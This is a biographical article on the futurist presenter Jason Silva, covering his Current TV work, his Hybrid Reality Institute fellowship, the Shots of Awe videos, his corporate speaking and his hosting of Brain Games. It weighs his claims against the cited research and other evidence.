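# Jason Silva: from Current TV host to Shots of Awe and Brain Games

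## Film school, Current TV and the Hybrid Reality Institute

Jason Silva (born 1982) is a Venezuelan-born American television host, short filmmaker and paid speaker who presents technology, including artificial intelligence, as a source of wonder. Many people know him from *Brain Games*, the National Geographic series about perception and the brain. In his short online films, he talks quickly about evolution, death and computers over music and sampled images. He also speaks at company conferences, and told the interviewer Stephen Dare (2018), in *Jason Silva*, that he gave keynotes to firms like IBM, Google and Intel. He is not an engineer or a scientist, but his views matter because people who would never open a book on machine intelligence may pick up an opinion about it from a two-minute video or a cable show about optical illusions.

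Silva popularizes other people's ideas, many of them from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and the author of *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil predicts a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The prediction relies on exponential technology, meaning technology whose performance or price improves by a roughly constant percentage each year, so that it keeps doubling. Silva told Dare that thirty ordinary steps take you thirty paces, but if every step doubles the distance you have covered, thirty steps take you about a billion. The arithmetic is correct (two multiplied by itself thirty times is 1,073,741,824), but whether a particular technology keeps doubling for thirty rounds depends on engineering and money.

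Kurzweil expects to benefit personally. The makers of Transcendent Man, a documentary about him, advertised an evening's discussion of immortality "becoming reality by 2045", and a Scientific American article on the film described his belief that people will transcend their biology's physical and intellectual limits within a few decades. This hope is part of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Techno-optimism is the broader, milder view that technology has on balance improved human life and will continue to do so, and it does not require believing that people will escape ageing or death.

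Silva uses the word "singularity" more loosely than Kurzweil does, as a metaphor for humans merging with their technology. When an interviewer for Know Your Meme's *Q&A with Futurist Jason Silva* (2012) asked him about the techno-optimist label, he called the metaphor beautiful and compared humanity to a caterpillar about to become a butterfly. In the same answer he insisted that exponential growth curves "are not a joke". He often presents the singularity as both a metaphor and a forecast. The difference matters because a metaphor gives no date and so can't be proved wrong the way a forecast can.

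### Miami and *Textures of Selfhood*

Silva grew up in Venezuela, speaking Spanish and English, and went to an international school. He told Dare that he attended the University of Miami from 2001 to 2005 and double-majored in film and philosophy. Those dates fit a 2006 *Los Angeles Times* article, *Your 15 Minutes Start Now*, in which Lynn Smith wrote that Silva had been a student there a year earlier, rooming with Max Lugavere, a New Yorker who also studied film.

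Silva and Lugavere made and starred in *Textures of Selfhood*, a short experimental documentary about hedonism and spirituality. In TheWrap's *‘Al Gore’s Boys’ Plant Hollywood Flag*, Silva summarized it as "Wine and sex," and Lugavere said they wanted to reconcile their lives as thinkers with their lives in South Beach, and to show that a person could have a religious experience with friends around and the right song playing.

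They were close to graduating and neither had a job. They heard that former US vice president Al Gore was starting a television network and wanted young storytellers, so they sent in the film. David Neuman, the network's president of programming, was working through thousands of submissions. According to The Advocate's *Dual Current* (2009), he called theirs "the Citizen Kane of the applicant pool" and flew the pair to California to offer them work as hosts and producers.

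### Six years at Current TV

Gore and the businessman Joel Hyatt launched Current TV in 2005. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Current TV CEO Mark Rosenthal steps down* (2011), they originally wanted to borrow from social media sites and attract younger viewers with programmes about their own culture, not to create a political channel. Janice Littlejohn (2006), in *It's electric, it's digital ... it's Current TV*, gave the target audience as 18- to 34-year-olds.

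The network built its programming around "pods", short films that mostly lasted three to eight minutes. Viewers made some of them and uploaded them to Current's website, where other members voted on which ones should air. Producers could also air a timely film without waiting for the vote. When Smith visited, nine months after launch, viewers supplied 30 percent of the programming, and Neuman hoped for half within a few years. Some contributors complained about low pay, constant repeats, or edits made without telling them.

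The number of homes that could receive Current grew from 28 million at the time of Smith's article to about 75 million in July 2011. These figures don't measure how many people watched, and by then the Los Angeles Times was calling the network "struggling".

In 2006, Silva and Lugavere were two of six young hosts at Current TV. They introduced other people's pods and made their own. For one pod, they took cameras to the streets around MacArthur Park in Los Angeles and bought a false identity document for Silva, to show how easily an illegal immigrant could get one. Anderson Cooper interviewed them about it on CNN the next day. The pod was ordinary reporting with a clear finding, very different from the rhapsodic work that later made Silva known.

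Salon (2005) criticized the hosting in a review from the network's first week, comparing Current to a moving documentary that a "semiliterate preteen" then retells in the shallowest terms. Its examples included two other presenters, one of whom watched a pod about dating in Iran and remarked on how lucky she was to be free. But the complaint was about the format, in which an attractive young person reacts to serious material that someone else has gathered, and Silva worked in that format for six years.

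For the first four of those years the pair were on air often but had no fixed slot. Lugavere described them to The Advocate as "the omnipresent default guys". In February 2009 they got a late-night hour, *Max and Jason: Still Up*, which ran on weeknights at midnight Eastern time. They chose short documentaries from around the world, many of which Current had already shown, and gave the context for each one between films. According to TV Guide's *Max and Jason*, viewers could join in by email, tweet or wall post. An episode on gay rights that April included pieces about a marriage amendment in Wisconsin, white gay men who adopt black children, and monogamy among young same-sex couples. In another episode, the screenwriter Bobby Moresco and the director Peter Bogdanovich talked about how to get into the film business. "We're conversationalists and curators," Silva told The Advocate, and the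 two also described themselves to the magazine as libertarian techno-optimists.

Silva is usually credited with hosting, writing and producing "over 100 hours of original content" at Current. The figure comes from speaker biographies, such as the one on the World Science Festival website, which speakers or their agents commonly supply. It is plausible as a count of airtime, since a new hour every weeknight would reach 100 hours in twenty weeks, but "original" is harder to accept because the programme relied on other people's films and repeated some of them.

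In *Brain-picking CurrentTV’s Max Lugavere & Jason Silva*, from February 2010, Maria Popova asked both men what a curator was for and how anyone could keep up quality when users made the material. Lugavere answered that attention is valuable and much of what circulates does not deserve it, so somebody has to point out what does. Silva said that a curator should be "a barometer of wow" and that good curators are easily moved and never fail to find spine-tingling content. He added that science can lack a good narrative and needs art direction, design and framing to make people feel it.

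This is a sensible rule for filling an hour with short documentaries, because the filmmakers have already done the reporting and the curator only has to notice which films are engaging. It works much worse for ideas, because a false claim about ageing can thrill an audience as much as a true one. Silva had described another standard ten months earlier, when he advised people in a Big Think interview to look at the evidence, question their own truths and distrust anyone with absolute faith in something unproven. The two rules are compatible if someone checks a claim before anyone presents it. Silva became responsible for that checking once he left Current and began making his own short films.

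Silva left Current TV in 2011. Al Jazeera bought Gore and Hyatt's network in January 2013, and the host Eliot Spitzer resigned over the new owner's plans for more international news and less liberal talk, as AlterNet's *Eliot Spitzer Leaving Current TV* (2013) reported.

### *The Immortalists*

While he was still introducing pods, Silva had started to write and make films about death. *Immortalism* (Silva, 2009) argues that people know they will die and cannot bear it. Following Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death*, Silva names three ways they console themselves: God, romantic love, and art that outlives its maker. He rejects all three. In his view, God never came, no lover can live up to being someone's god, marriages sink into routine, and artists die even if they leave a masterpiece. He then turns to Alan Harrington, author of *The Immortalist*, who wanted medicine to fight death as it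 had fought smallpox and polio.

The comparison with smallpox answers people who think we should accept death because it is natural, since smallpox was natural too and no one regrets its eradication. But it gives no reason to think that the project would succeed. Vaccination defeated smallpox by training the body against a single virus, and ageing is not an infection. To argue that the project is feasible, Silva relies on Harrington's list of other triumphs, including space travel, nuclear power and birth control, and he cites no result from research on ageing. Even if he is right that all three consolations fail, and medicine may be the only hope left, it could still be unlikely to succeed.

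The eight-minute film *The Immortalists* came out in 2010. According to Nikola Danaylov (2010), Silva finds no acceptable answer to death in any religion or philosophy, so he interviews scientists and futurists who claim that technology can solve the problem and eventually will. They include Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to reverse ageing.

### The Hybrid Reality Institute

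In 2011 Silva became a fellow of the Hybrid Reality Institute, a small New York organisation that described itself as a "research and advisory group". Ayesha Khanna, a technology strategist, and her husband Parag Khanna, a writer on geopolitics, founded the institute. Their stated mission was to consider what human-technology co-evolution implies for business, society and politics. Co-evolution here is the idea that people and their tools shape each other over time.

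The institute did research on cities, on technology and security, and on education. It held invitation-only salons in places from Singapore to London, and listed twelve of them from between March 2010 and May 2012. It also advised clients, including governments and multinational corporations, under the slogan "Techno-sherpas for the 21st century".

By January 2013 the institute listed 22 fellows. They included Richard Doyle, a professor at Penn State; Daniel Moore, a scientist at IBM; Lea Bajc, a technology investor; a laser holographer; and an artist in residence, Shane Hope, whose entry advertised "prescient peek-a-boo plunderware portraiture". Silva's entry described him as a filmmaker, "gonzo journalist" and founding host at Current, and listed *The Immortalists*, a film he had made before he joined, as his work.

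His contribution to the institute was mostly writing. Its blog, collected on Big Think's *Parag and Ayesha Khanna* page, carried his guest posts on pattern recognition and the interconnection of knowledge, a dialogue with Doyle, and an interview with Barry Ptolemy, the director of *Transcendent Man*. In one post Silva praised Timothy Leary and Buckminster Fuller as "performing philosophers" who used the media to spread large ideas, and said he found the notion very appealing. He soon began calling himself a "performance philosopher". Silva is not among the researchers the institute named for each of its projects. He appears at one of its twelve salons, an August 2010 dinner in Beverly Hills about immersive media.

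The fellowship meant that the Khannas found Silva interesting and that he shared their subject. The institute published no criteria for choosing fellows and no list of their duties, and nothing suggests that anyone reviewed their work as a university department would. Its founders also used the rank playfully. In *A Robot Becomes a Fellow at a Think-Tank*, Khanna and Khanna announced that they had given "the full rank of Fellow" to Data, a small robot that performed stand-up comedy, though they later listed it as a junior researcher alongside three children. Still, "fellow" sounds academic to most readers, and Silva cited the fellowship as a credential in his author's note to *On the Creating and Sharing of Awe*, an essay for Vice.

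### Morozov's attack

The institute's best-known critic was Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian writer who made his name attacking optimism about the internet. In August 2012 he reviewed the Khannas' short book *Hybrid Reality* in "The Naked and the TED", published in *The New Republic*. The Khannas argued that humanity was entering a "Hybrid Age", in which people no longer just coexist with technology but evolve with it, as a prelude to the singularity.

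Morozov's best objection is that the Hybrid Age is not new. He quotes the bioethicist Daniel Callahan, who wrote in 1971 that "to be human is to be technological", and notes that José Ortega y Gasset made much the same point in 1939. If they were right, people have always been hybrids. Morozov also accuses the Khannas of using the German word *Technik* so broadly that it can mean anything, and of admiring the technocrats of China and Singapore while ignoring what their subjects give up. He calls the institute a for-profit consulting firm whose main achievement was persuading TED to publish its "verbose marketing brochure" as a book.

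The charge that the institute was a consultancy holds up. It openly sought clients, and the Milken Institute, in a later biography of Parag Khanna, described Hybrid Reality as "a boutique geostrategic advisory firm". That does not make its ideas wrong, and the argument about history does not depend on whether the Khannas were paid. Morozov's manner also has critics. Joshua Cohen, who gave him a fellowship at Stanford, told Columbia Journalism Review for *Evgeny vs. the internet* (2014) that Morozov had written nothing that would survive the scrutiny he gives to others. It is unclear whether the Khannas ever replied to Morozov in print.

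Morozov never mentions Silva. He was criticizing the Khannas and TED, and it would be unfair to apply his remarks about charlatans to a fellow who had no part in the book. His historical objection applies only partly to Silva, who told Know Your Meme that "all that we create is of nature too" and told Dare that language is a technology. Those views are closer to Callahan's than to the Khannas'. But Silva's image of a caterpillar about to become a butterfly implies that something unprecedented is under way, and anyone who claims that needs to answer Morozov's objection by explaining what has changed.

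## Short films, Shots of Awe and the lecture stage

While still at Current TV, Silva announced a documentary called *Turning Into Gods*. He and Sean Puglisi had edited a teaser by May 2010. In his pitch *Are Humans Turning Into Gods?*, for the technology site Gizmodo, Silva promised interviews with "the world's most interesting minds". He wrote that biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence would turn people into "Paradise Engineers", a phrase he took from the philosopher David Pearce. The editor who introduced the pitch called Silva "quite optimistic" and added, "I'm not so sure".

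Silva seems never to have released the film. In about 2012, when Will Guess asked him for a release date in *8 Questions with Jason Silva*, he said the film was "on pause" because National Geographic had just hired him to host a show about the brain. He does not mention the film on his current website, *Humanizing the future*. The closest thing he released was probably *The Road to the Singularity*, a 20-minute special on the same three technologies, which an online film database dates to February 2016.

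Silva kept making trailers but stopped promising full films to go with them. In a CNN column, *Ideas, Awe, and Euphoria* (2012), he called his short videos "shots of philosophical espresso" and trailers for ideas, and said they were "not a substitute for a book or academic paper". Most ran two or three minutes. One of the first, *The Beginning of Infinity*, shares its title with a book by the physicist David Deutsch. Silva showed it in October 2011 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on smarter-than-human machines.

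TED, the organisation known for its short talks, opened its TEDGlobal conference in Edinburgh in June 2012 with Silva's film *Radical Openness*, before an audience that had paid $6,000 each, according to Open Culture's *Jason Silva Preaches the Gospel of “Radical Openness” in Espresso-Fueled Video* (2012). The film presents ideas as replicators that leap from brain to brain like organisms, a notion from the biologist Richard Dawkins. Silva credited Dawkins, Kurzweil and several popular science writers as inspirations. Bix Sigurdsson composed and performed the music.

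Silva told HD Pro Guide that his fast voice-over required many images, so he searched Shutterstock's stock footage library by keyword until he had one for "everything I was speaking about". In *We want you to be Radically Open*, Van Mensvoort (2012) admired the films for making references as scientific papers do, and wondered whether science was "going video". The comparison is too generous, because a scientific reference lets the reader check a particular claim, while a viewer who catches a thinker's name in a fast montage learns mainly whom Silva has been reading.

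In an essay for Vice, Silva argues that montage can be more than decoration. He cites *Koyaanisqatsi*, a documentary whose time-lapse footage shows Manhattan traffic pulsing through synchronised lights, a rhythm that people on the pavement don't notice. Silva concludes that editing can reveal patterns we would otherwise miss. The example is a good one, but it supports his own montages less well. *Koyaanisqatsi* shows the traffic itself, so the rhythm is really there. Silva chose his stock images to fit sentences he had already spoken, so the images can't be evidence for those sentences.

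### Inside one film

*Shots of Awe* turned the short films into a weekly series, with new ones appearing on Tuesdays. It was one of the short series on TestTube, an online video network that Discovery Communications launched on 23 May 2013, along with *Scam School*, about bar tricks and street cons, and *Nature Hates You* (Discovery Communications, 2013). One of the earliest films was "Awe". In *"Performance Philosopher" Jason Silva Introduces Mind-Altering New Video Series, "Shots of Awe"*, Jones (2013) described its "machine-gun editing" and said it had convinced him that Silva was on to something. The blogger David Kanigan posted the film's words that December in *We have eyes yet see not. Ears that hear not* (2013), so readers can follow how Silva built it.

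He opens by contrasting banality with wonder, and blames banality on mental habits. He then cites hedonic adaptation, a term from psychology, and explains it as a stimulus becoming invisible when people meet it repeatedly, because the brain has already mapped it. Psychologists would usually call that habituation. Hedonic adaptation is the way pleasure or distress fades as people get used to a change in their lives. The two effects are slightly different, but both are real, so the error matters little.

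Silva quotes Samuel Taylor Coleridge's line about what familiarity does to the senses, "We have eyes yet see not", without naming its author. The line contains the whole argument of the film. He credits a book, *The Wondering Brain*, with the advice that people can bring on wonder by briefly scrambling the self, and he cites Henry Miller on the world to be found in a blade of grass. He takes from Darwin a sequence in which close attention grows into surprise, then astonishment, then "stupefied amazement", and he adds at once, "That's what rapture is." Darwin's next sentence, in *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals*, describes that last state as closely akin to terror, but Silva ends the quotation before this frightening side of awe.

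After Darwin, he mostly stops arguing. He strings together descriptions ("rhapsodic, ecstatic, bursting forth") and tells viewers that these moments "would make the final cut" of a life. The images move as quickly as his speech. Tubefilter's *‘Shots of Awe’ Combines Trippy Visuals With Heady Ideas* (2013) described a rapid speech over a montage of "cool images", and the New Statesman, which interviewed Silva later that year, mentioned shots of babies being born and galaxies burning out.

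At the end, Silva slows down to explain that to be inspired means to breathe in. He says the word comes from Greek, though its root is Latin. He says the universe passes through our brains and comes out as poetry, and so we have a responsibility to awe. The phrase is the title of a book by the astronomer Rebecca Elson, which Silva had quoted in an earlier essay on performing philosophers.

The script of "Awe" makes one claim, that familiarity dulls perception and attention can restore it. The claim is old and true, and many people need to hear it again. The film ends by invoking a "responsibility" to feel awe, but nothing earlier in it supports such a duty. The music and images of galaxies make this jump easy to miss.

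### The case for performing philosophy

Silva defends the format with a story about Timothy Leary, the psychologist who campaigned for LSD. He told it to Ross Andersen for an April 2012 profile in The Atlantic. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan visited Leary in prison and warned him that he could not compete "in the marketplace of ideas" from the fringe unless he refined his packaging. Leary learned to smile and, once free, went on talk shows to discuss virtual reality. Silva likes to quote Leary's conclusion that in an information age you don't teach philosophy, "You perform it."

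Silva's argument is roughly that ideas compete for limited attention, and academic writing fails to win it even when its ideas are good. Anyone who wants a philosophical idea to affect how people live therefore has to make it as watchable as whatever else is on. He described this competition to Dare as "a propaganda race in the attention economy". Some academics agree with him about packaging ideas. In *The Most Interesting Neuroethicist and Philosopher You've Never Met*, on the American Journal of Bioethics blog, McGee wrote that Silva was probably right that scholars know nothing about it.

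This is a convincing account of why ideas spread, but Leary is weak evidence for anything more, since his charm would have got him onto talk shows whether or not he was right about cyberspace. Silva's better defence is that his videos work like trailers, which send people to the film. If viewers of "Awe" go on to read Coleridge or Darwin, it hardly matters that the quotations were hasty, though nobody seems to have measured how many do.

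In *Concrete Playground meets techno-philosopher Jason Silva*, the interviewer, Costello (2012), told Silva that he used to devour long novels but now struggled with them, and that he blamed "easy-to-digest, pretty, shiny things" like Silva's films. Silva replied that there was plenty of philosophical writing online but very little engaging short video, and that he wanted to offer an alternative to *Jersey Shore*, a reality show about young people partying. He conceded that short bursts of inspiration can be addictive and that people have to ration them, but said the problem would disappear once biotechnology let us upgrade our brains, like adding memory to a computer. The first part of his answer is reasonable, but the technology in the second part does not exist, so it cannot help Costello with his reading now.

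"Awe makes us nicer people," Silva told Lore Oxford of *Dazed* in 2013. He said studies show that regular encounters with awe leave behind feelings of well-being, compassion and altruism, which he called "a great moral justification". In his notes to a 2012 film, *The Biological Advantage of Being Awestruck*, he cited a Stanford study as finding that awe is "clinically good for you".

The researchers, Melanie Rudd, Kathleen Vohs and Jennifer Aaker, were more careful in their summary, which Smithsonian magazine quotes in *How The Feeling We Call Awe Helped Humans Conquer the Planet* (2012). People who felt awe thought they had more time available and became less impatient. They also reported a stronger desire to spend time helping others, and a small dose of awe gave them a "momentary boost" in life satisfaction. Silva has the direction right, but people who want to help may not do so, and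 a momentary boost isn't the lasting change of character he describes. The summary mentions no patients or treatment, so "clinically" is his own addition. Perhaps people who seek out awe for years do become kinder, but an experiment on small doses can't show that.

In the same notes, Silva relies on the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who proposed that natural selection favoured a capacity for enchantment because it gives people a reason to go on living. This is an attractive hypothesis about a process nobody observed, but Silva presents it as fact.

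Silva also put research on awe to commercial use. In 2015 he spoke at Discovery's NewFronts presentation in New York, part of an annual series of events where online video companies court advertisers. According to The Drum's *How Discovery Digital Networks is using awe to create engaging content* (2015), he quoted a Berkeley study on how having your mind blown makes you feel more connected. He also stressed that awe encourages people to share videos, whereas the benefit described in Dazed was greater altruism.

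### Sydney, vodka and the speaking circuit

Silva returned to the theme of the abandoned documentary on 30 September 2012, in a talk called *We Are the Gods Now* at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas in the Sydney Opera House. He had told Costello beforehand that he would argue that computers that once filled half a building now fit in a pocket, and will shrink to the size of a blood cell if the trend continues. He also said that biology is becoming an information technology, and that people will one day compose genomes the way they compose verse. "History tells us this is what we should expect," he said. After the talk he signed autographs, and he told Dare that one woman hugged him and began to cry. He said a man of about 65 had also wept after a keynote he gave for Intel at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas.

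Companies soon made up much of his audience. His biography on the Mozilla Festival page for *Awe as an Antidote to the Grid with Jason Silva* (2025) lists Oracle, Cisco, Microsoft, Accenture and PepsiCo among his clients, along with unnamed "heads of state". For Dolby, the audio company, he spoke about soundscapes that "condition our inner spaces". In 2013 he fronted a campaign for Russian Standard Vodka, with a 60-second television advertisement and an online short that used vodka-making to show how manmade and natural systems mirror each other. Ron Fricke, who shot the time-lapse footage, had also been the cinematographer of *Koyaanisqatsi*, a film Silva had held up as a model.

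Silva's publicity is unreliable on two points, the first being the size of his audience. HD Pro Guide reported nearly two million views on Vimeo by early 2013. At about the end of that year, an archived copy of TestTube's *Shots of Awe* page on YouTube showed 71,140 subscribers, and its six latest films had between 18,708 and 49,098 views each. A slow-motion clip from another TestTube series, "Measuring Your Dumbness With A Ruler", had almost 940,000. By December 2016, the author's note to Silva (2016), in *The Beginning is Near*, gave more than 100 million views across platforms like Facebook and YouTube. The Mozilla Festival biography of November 2025 gave over 500 million, but in 2026 Silva's own website still gives "100M+".

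Views could have risen from tens of thousands per film to 100 million in three years, because Facebook was promoting video heavily and counted a view after three seconds. The later figures are harder to reconcile. Either the festival's number is wrong or Silva's website understates his views by about 400 million. The larger figures come from his own publicity, as does the one for his hours at Current TV, and nobody has published an independent count.

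The other weak spot is the claim on Silva's website that The Atlantic described him as "Part Timothy Leary, part Ray Kurzweil, and part Neo from The Matrix". Guess also credited the magazine with the line in about 2012. But Singularity Hub, a technology news site, had printed it in December 2011, four months before The Atlantic's profile. The Atlantic called him "a Timothy Leary for the Viral Video age" and a "full-time walking, talking TEDTalk". Silva's 2016 biography kept the two Leary comparisons separate, as did the one put online by Helena, an organisation that lists him as a member. At some point his website merged them, crediting a national magazine with praise from a site devoted to his favourite subject.

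### "Shots of Awe is art"

Leila Antakly attended Silva's talk in Los Angeles and described it in *Bliss, Wonder and Awe with a Side of Baloney* (2026). At the climax, he ecstatically quoted Flaubert's comparison of human speech to a cracked kettle on which we tap rhythms for bears to dance to, and people nodded. Outside, several of them were queuing for a selfie and told her they had no idea what the point of the talk had been.

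She thinks Silva truly loves ideas, and that he has introduced Flaubert and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, the psychologist who studied absorption in a task, to millions who would not have found them otherwise. He makes thinking look desirable, and the audience queued for his autograph after a philosophy talk. But she also says that speed and confidence can replace depth, that much of the content was "abstract pseudo-science", and that the audience nods "partly because disagreeing would require keeping up". The last criticism is the most damaging, because a theatre audience, unlike someone watching a film at home, can't pause to look up hedonic adaptation.

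The Next Web (2022) also struggled with a six-minute *Shots of Awe* film about humans as "gods and worms", finding its exact point "difficult to describe". Silva had answered similar complaints years before. "Shots of Awe is art," he told the libertarian magazine Reason in an interview from about the start of 2016. "I am not a professor. I am an enthusiast and an artist." Antakly partly agrees. She considers him closer to an artist than a philosopher and thinks people who expect a lecture are bound to be frustrated.

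The reply mostly works for the films, since "Awe" is closer to a poem than to a paper and nobody expects footnotes in a poem. Todd Krainin, who produced the Reason interview, also found that in conversation Silva was well aware of the gap between his poetic visions and what science can currently do. Silva was less careful with other interviewers. In 2013 he told the New Statesman, "We're going to cure ageing!" and added that desalination would provide more water than we could ever need. The reply works less well for these claims, which were forecasts made in an ordinary interview.

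The reply is weakest when a company pays for a talk about the future. The speakers' bureau BCC promotes Silva with the claim that exponential technology is "disrupting established industries", which a manager could reasonably use for planning. If the growth curves are wrong, the manager has bought bad advice, however well Silva delivered it. A consultant has to let his claims be checked, even if an artist doesn't, and for much of his career Silva has used the same material as both art and advice.

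He may have noticed the difficulty, since his website now states, "This is not prediction," and offers clients "a cognitive reframe for people living inside change". That is a more honest description of what he sells, and a company that wants its staff to feel less afraid of new technology may get good value from it. But the keynotes on the same page still depend on claims about the world, including what artificial intelligence will make abundant and where the advantage will move as a result, and the reframe would be a poor purchase if the claims behind it were false.

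The artist's defence fits Silva's talk at the Mozilla Festival on 8 November 2025 much better, because he was describing his own experience and didn't need a growth curve to support it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, billed the talk as a journey outside the algorithms, with Silva as his own test subject. He talked about giving up the car for a bicycle and using AI to make self-portraits of his emotions. The talk was also a change of emphasis for someone who owes his audience to YouTube and Facebook, since Mozilla listed "the scrolling feeds" among the things people should unlearn.

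Silva has also published two books, *The Ecstatic States of America* and *Sacred Derangement*. The Alchemist's Kitchen's page for the second describes it as "part personal manifesto, part ecstatic field manual", meant to help readers surrender to mystery and have "many laughing fits". The page also mentions an awakening "planetary mind" and the merger of biology with information. In 2012 Silva told CNN's readers that his videos were trailers and no substitute for a book. Judging by that description, *Sacred Derangement* also seems to preview ideas without developing them.

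## Hosting Brain Games and Origins for National Geographic

Silva became widely known through *Brain Games*, a series he neither created nor produced. It is about how people perceive, remember and decide. Viewers try a task at home and make a mistake, and then an expert explains what went wrong. National Geographic first broadcast it in October 2011 as a three-part special, with the actor Neil Patrick Harris as its unseen narrator. Apollo Robbins, a sleight-of-hand artist, appeared as an expert on distraction. He had once picked the pockets of Secret Service agents travelling with Jimmy Carter, according to Live Science's *New 'Brain Games' TV Show is Mind Blowing*.

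The channel brought *Brain Games* back as a half-hour series on 22 April 2013, with Silva as host and Robbins still taking part. In Cablefax's *An Interview with Jason Silva of Nat Geo's "Brain Games"* (January 2014), Silva said his online videos had got him the job. He also said that the show's creators, Jerry Kolber and Adam Davis, worked through topics with a group of writers, researchers searched for published experiments, and scientists helped turn them into games that people could play in front of a television. Television Academy's *Filling the Think Tank* (2016) quoted Silva calling the process "really collaborative" and reported that he consulted neuroscientists alongside the producers and writers.

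Unlike his own films, this arrangement gave Silva other people to check a claim before he presented it. Viewers could also check part of the claim themselves by playing the games.

### Twenty-seven footballs

"Focus Pocus", the first episode with Silva, opens with him asking viewers to count the footballs that cross the screen. Two pupils described the game to their school newspaper, the Elder HS Quill, in *Brain Games gives our curious questions some answers*. Jake Hoferer correctly counted 27 but missed a scoreboard in the background that read "There are 27 footballs, stop counting". Andrew Holiday also missed it, although the letters were in bright colours.

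Silva then asks viewers to judge from a side angle whether a field goal is good. Holiday watched the kick and learned from the replay that three cheerleaders on the sideline had taken their tops off. In a later scene, according to a library catalogue's summary of National Geographic's *Focus Pocus* (2013), three people fail to notice that the cheerleaders 15 feet away are men dressed as women.

The episode's expert is Brian Scholl, a psychologist who directs Yale's Perception and Cognition Laboratory. Scholl defined the effect, inattentional blindness, in a short clip that accompanies MIT's *Improving Observation Skills* (2014). He said the eyes take in far more than the brain can process, so people have to select a very small part. If their attention is elsewhere, they will "completely fail to consciously perceive" even a conspicuous unexpected object in front of them. The episode synopsis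 on Apple TV's *Brain Games* (2013) similarly describes the brain as picking out what seems most important and filtering out the rest "as if it was never there".

Psychologists have reproduced the effect for half a century. In the most famous version, which Dan Simons helped devise, people count basketball passes while a woman in a gorilla suit walks through the game, and about half don't report seeing her. Simons appeared in a later episode of *Brain Games* and still studies the effect. Ding, Simons and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Familiar Objects More Likely to Be Noticed in an Inattentional Blindness Task?* that people notice an upright cartoon face more often than a scrambled one.

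More recent research casts doubt on the word "completely." In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested more than 25,000 people. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer while a red line flashed up at one side. They were then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual and which side the line was on. Of those who said they had noticed nothing, 63.6 percent still chose the correct side, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

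Another of their experiments was much closer to the football game. People counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a display, about 28 times in 17 seconds, while an orange or green shape crossed it for five seconds. As a group, the 2,339 people who denied seeing the shape still did better than chance on its colour and form, but not on its location. The researchers also asked people who were shown no extra shape the same question, to measure how readily people say "yes" when there is nothing to see. They concluded that people in these experiments say "no" when they are unsure.

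The advantage over guessing was small. For someone with no bias towards either answer, the scores in the counting experiment would mean being right about 52 percent of the time on colour and 55 percent on form. So the synopsis overstates the effect, but not by much for a task like counting footballs. The show was also in line with the science of its day, since Nartker and colleagues describe total unawareness as the consensus view that they set out to challenge.

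A television programme also can't reproduce laboratory conditions for long. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 paper, explains that people who expect a surprise keep some attention free to look for it, so an experimenter is no longer testing inattention. The footballs came at the start of the first episode, when viewers had little reason to be suspicious. Viewers had already been fooled once when the cheerleaders appeared, so Holiday's second mistake is more impressive, although the test was less like the standard experiment.

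(The synopsis also describes peripheral vision as blurrier than a mobile phone camera from 1998. It is right about the blur, but manufacturers did not sell camera phones until about 1999.)

### Ratings, countries and an Emmy nomination

The channel showed two episodes on the opening night. According to Broadcasting & Cable's *Nat Geo's 'Brain Games' Is Highest-Rated Series Launch*, the first drew 1.6 million viewers and the second 1.5 million, and their average of 1.5 million was the channel's record for a series premiere. National Geographic had already ordered more episodes. A company announcement in Broadcast Beat's *Is Your Brain Bored* (2014) called *Brain Games* the top-rated series across all its channels worldwide in 2013. The American audience later shrank, and episodes in 2015 drew between 400,000 and 773,000 viewers.

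Silva's biographies say that the show aired in "over 100" countries, or in 171. The second number probably comes from the channel's publicity. In its launch announcement, National Geographic Channel (2013) said that the channel was available in 440 million homes in 171 countries. The announcement doesn't show whether *Brain Games* aired in all of those countries or how many people watched it. In the United States, 84 million homes could receive the channel on the night when 1.5 million people tuned in.

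Silva hosted six seasons of *Brain Games*, from 2013 to 2016. Episode guides usually number them two to seven because they count the 2011 special as the first. The producers moved the show out of the studio in 2015. For Silva's last season, in 2016, they doubled the episode length to an hour and chose locations that suited the themes, including London, New Orleans and Jerusalem. The Jerusalem episode covered the neuroscience of religious experience.

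The comedian Keegan-Michael Key took over as host for a new version in 2020, in which celebrities did the challenges and the science communicator Cara Santa Maria helped explain them. Its makers said in Cynopsis' *Brain Games Reimagined at Nat Geo* that it "isn't a game show", since the guests "play for knowledge". Another comedian, Chuck Nice, hosted a ninth season in 2022.

The Television Academy nominated *Brain Games* for Outstanding Informational Series or Special, naming five producers and "Jason Silva, Host" as nominees (Television Academy, 2013). Its entry for Silva credits him with one nomination and no wins. He can fairly call himself an Emmy nominee, but the category honours programmes, and the Academy did not single out his presenting. Silva is listed only as host, whereas Anthony Bourdain, whose *Parts Unknown* competed in the same category, is listed as executive producer and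 host.

### What a viewer could learn

Cablefax's interviewer, Michael Grebb, described the show as the latest brain research with a bit of "mindless fun". Whether the fun distracts from the research depends on what viewers need to learn.

Scholl's clip contains a good argument for teaching this material to a mass audience. He said that a driver talking on the phone may take extra care to check the blind spot but will never make a special effort to see what is straight ahead, because people assume they see whatever is in front of their open eyes. That assumption is false and could kill someone. People can correct it without knowing about response bias or the details of an experiment, but they need to believe that the effect applies to them. Missing a scoreboard in bright letters themselves is more persuasive than reading that other people missed a gorilla.

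In this respect *Brain Games* is better than Silva's short films, whose images only illustrate his script. A viewer who misses the scoreboard provides a small piece of evidence. Teachers have found this useful. For example, TeacherTube user Gingerjantz (2017) posted a segment for eighth-grade science in which viewers count the jumps of two girls in green during a fast skipping routine.

But the game only shows viewers that they made a mistake, and they have to trust the experts to explain why. The Quill's writer said viewers would at first wonder whether any "credible studies" lay behind what Silva told them, and was reassured by the number of experts taking part. Nine of the thirteen experts in the channel's launch announcement held university posts, and several, including Scholl and Simons, were explaining effects they had studied themselves.

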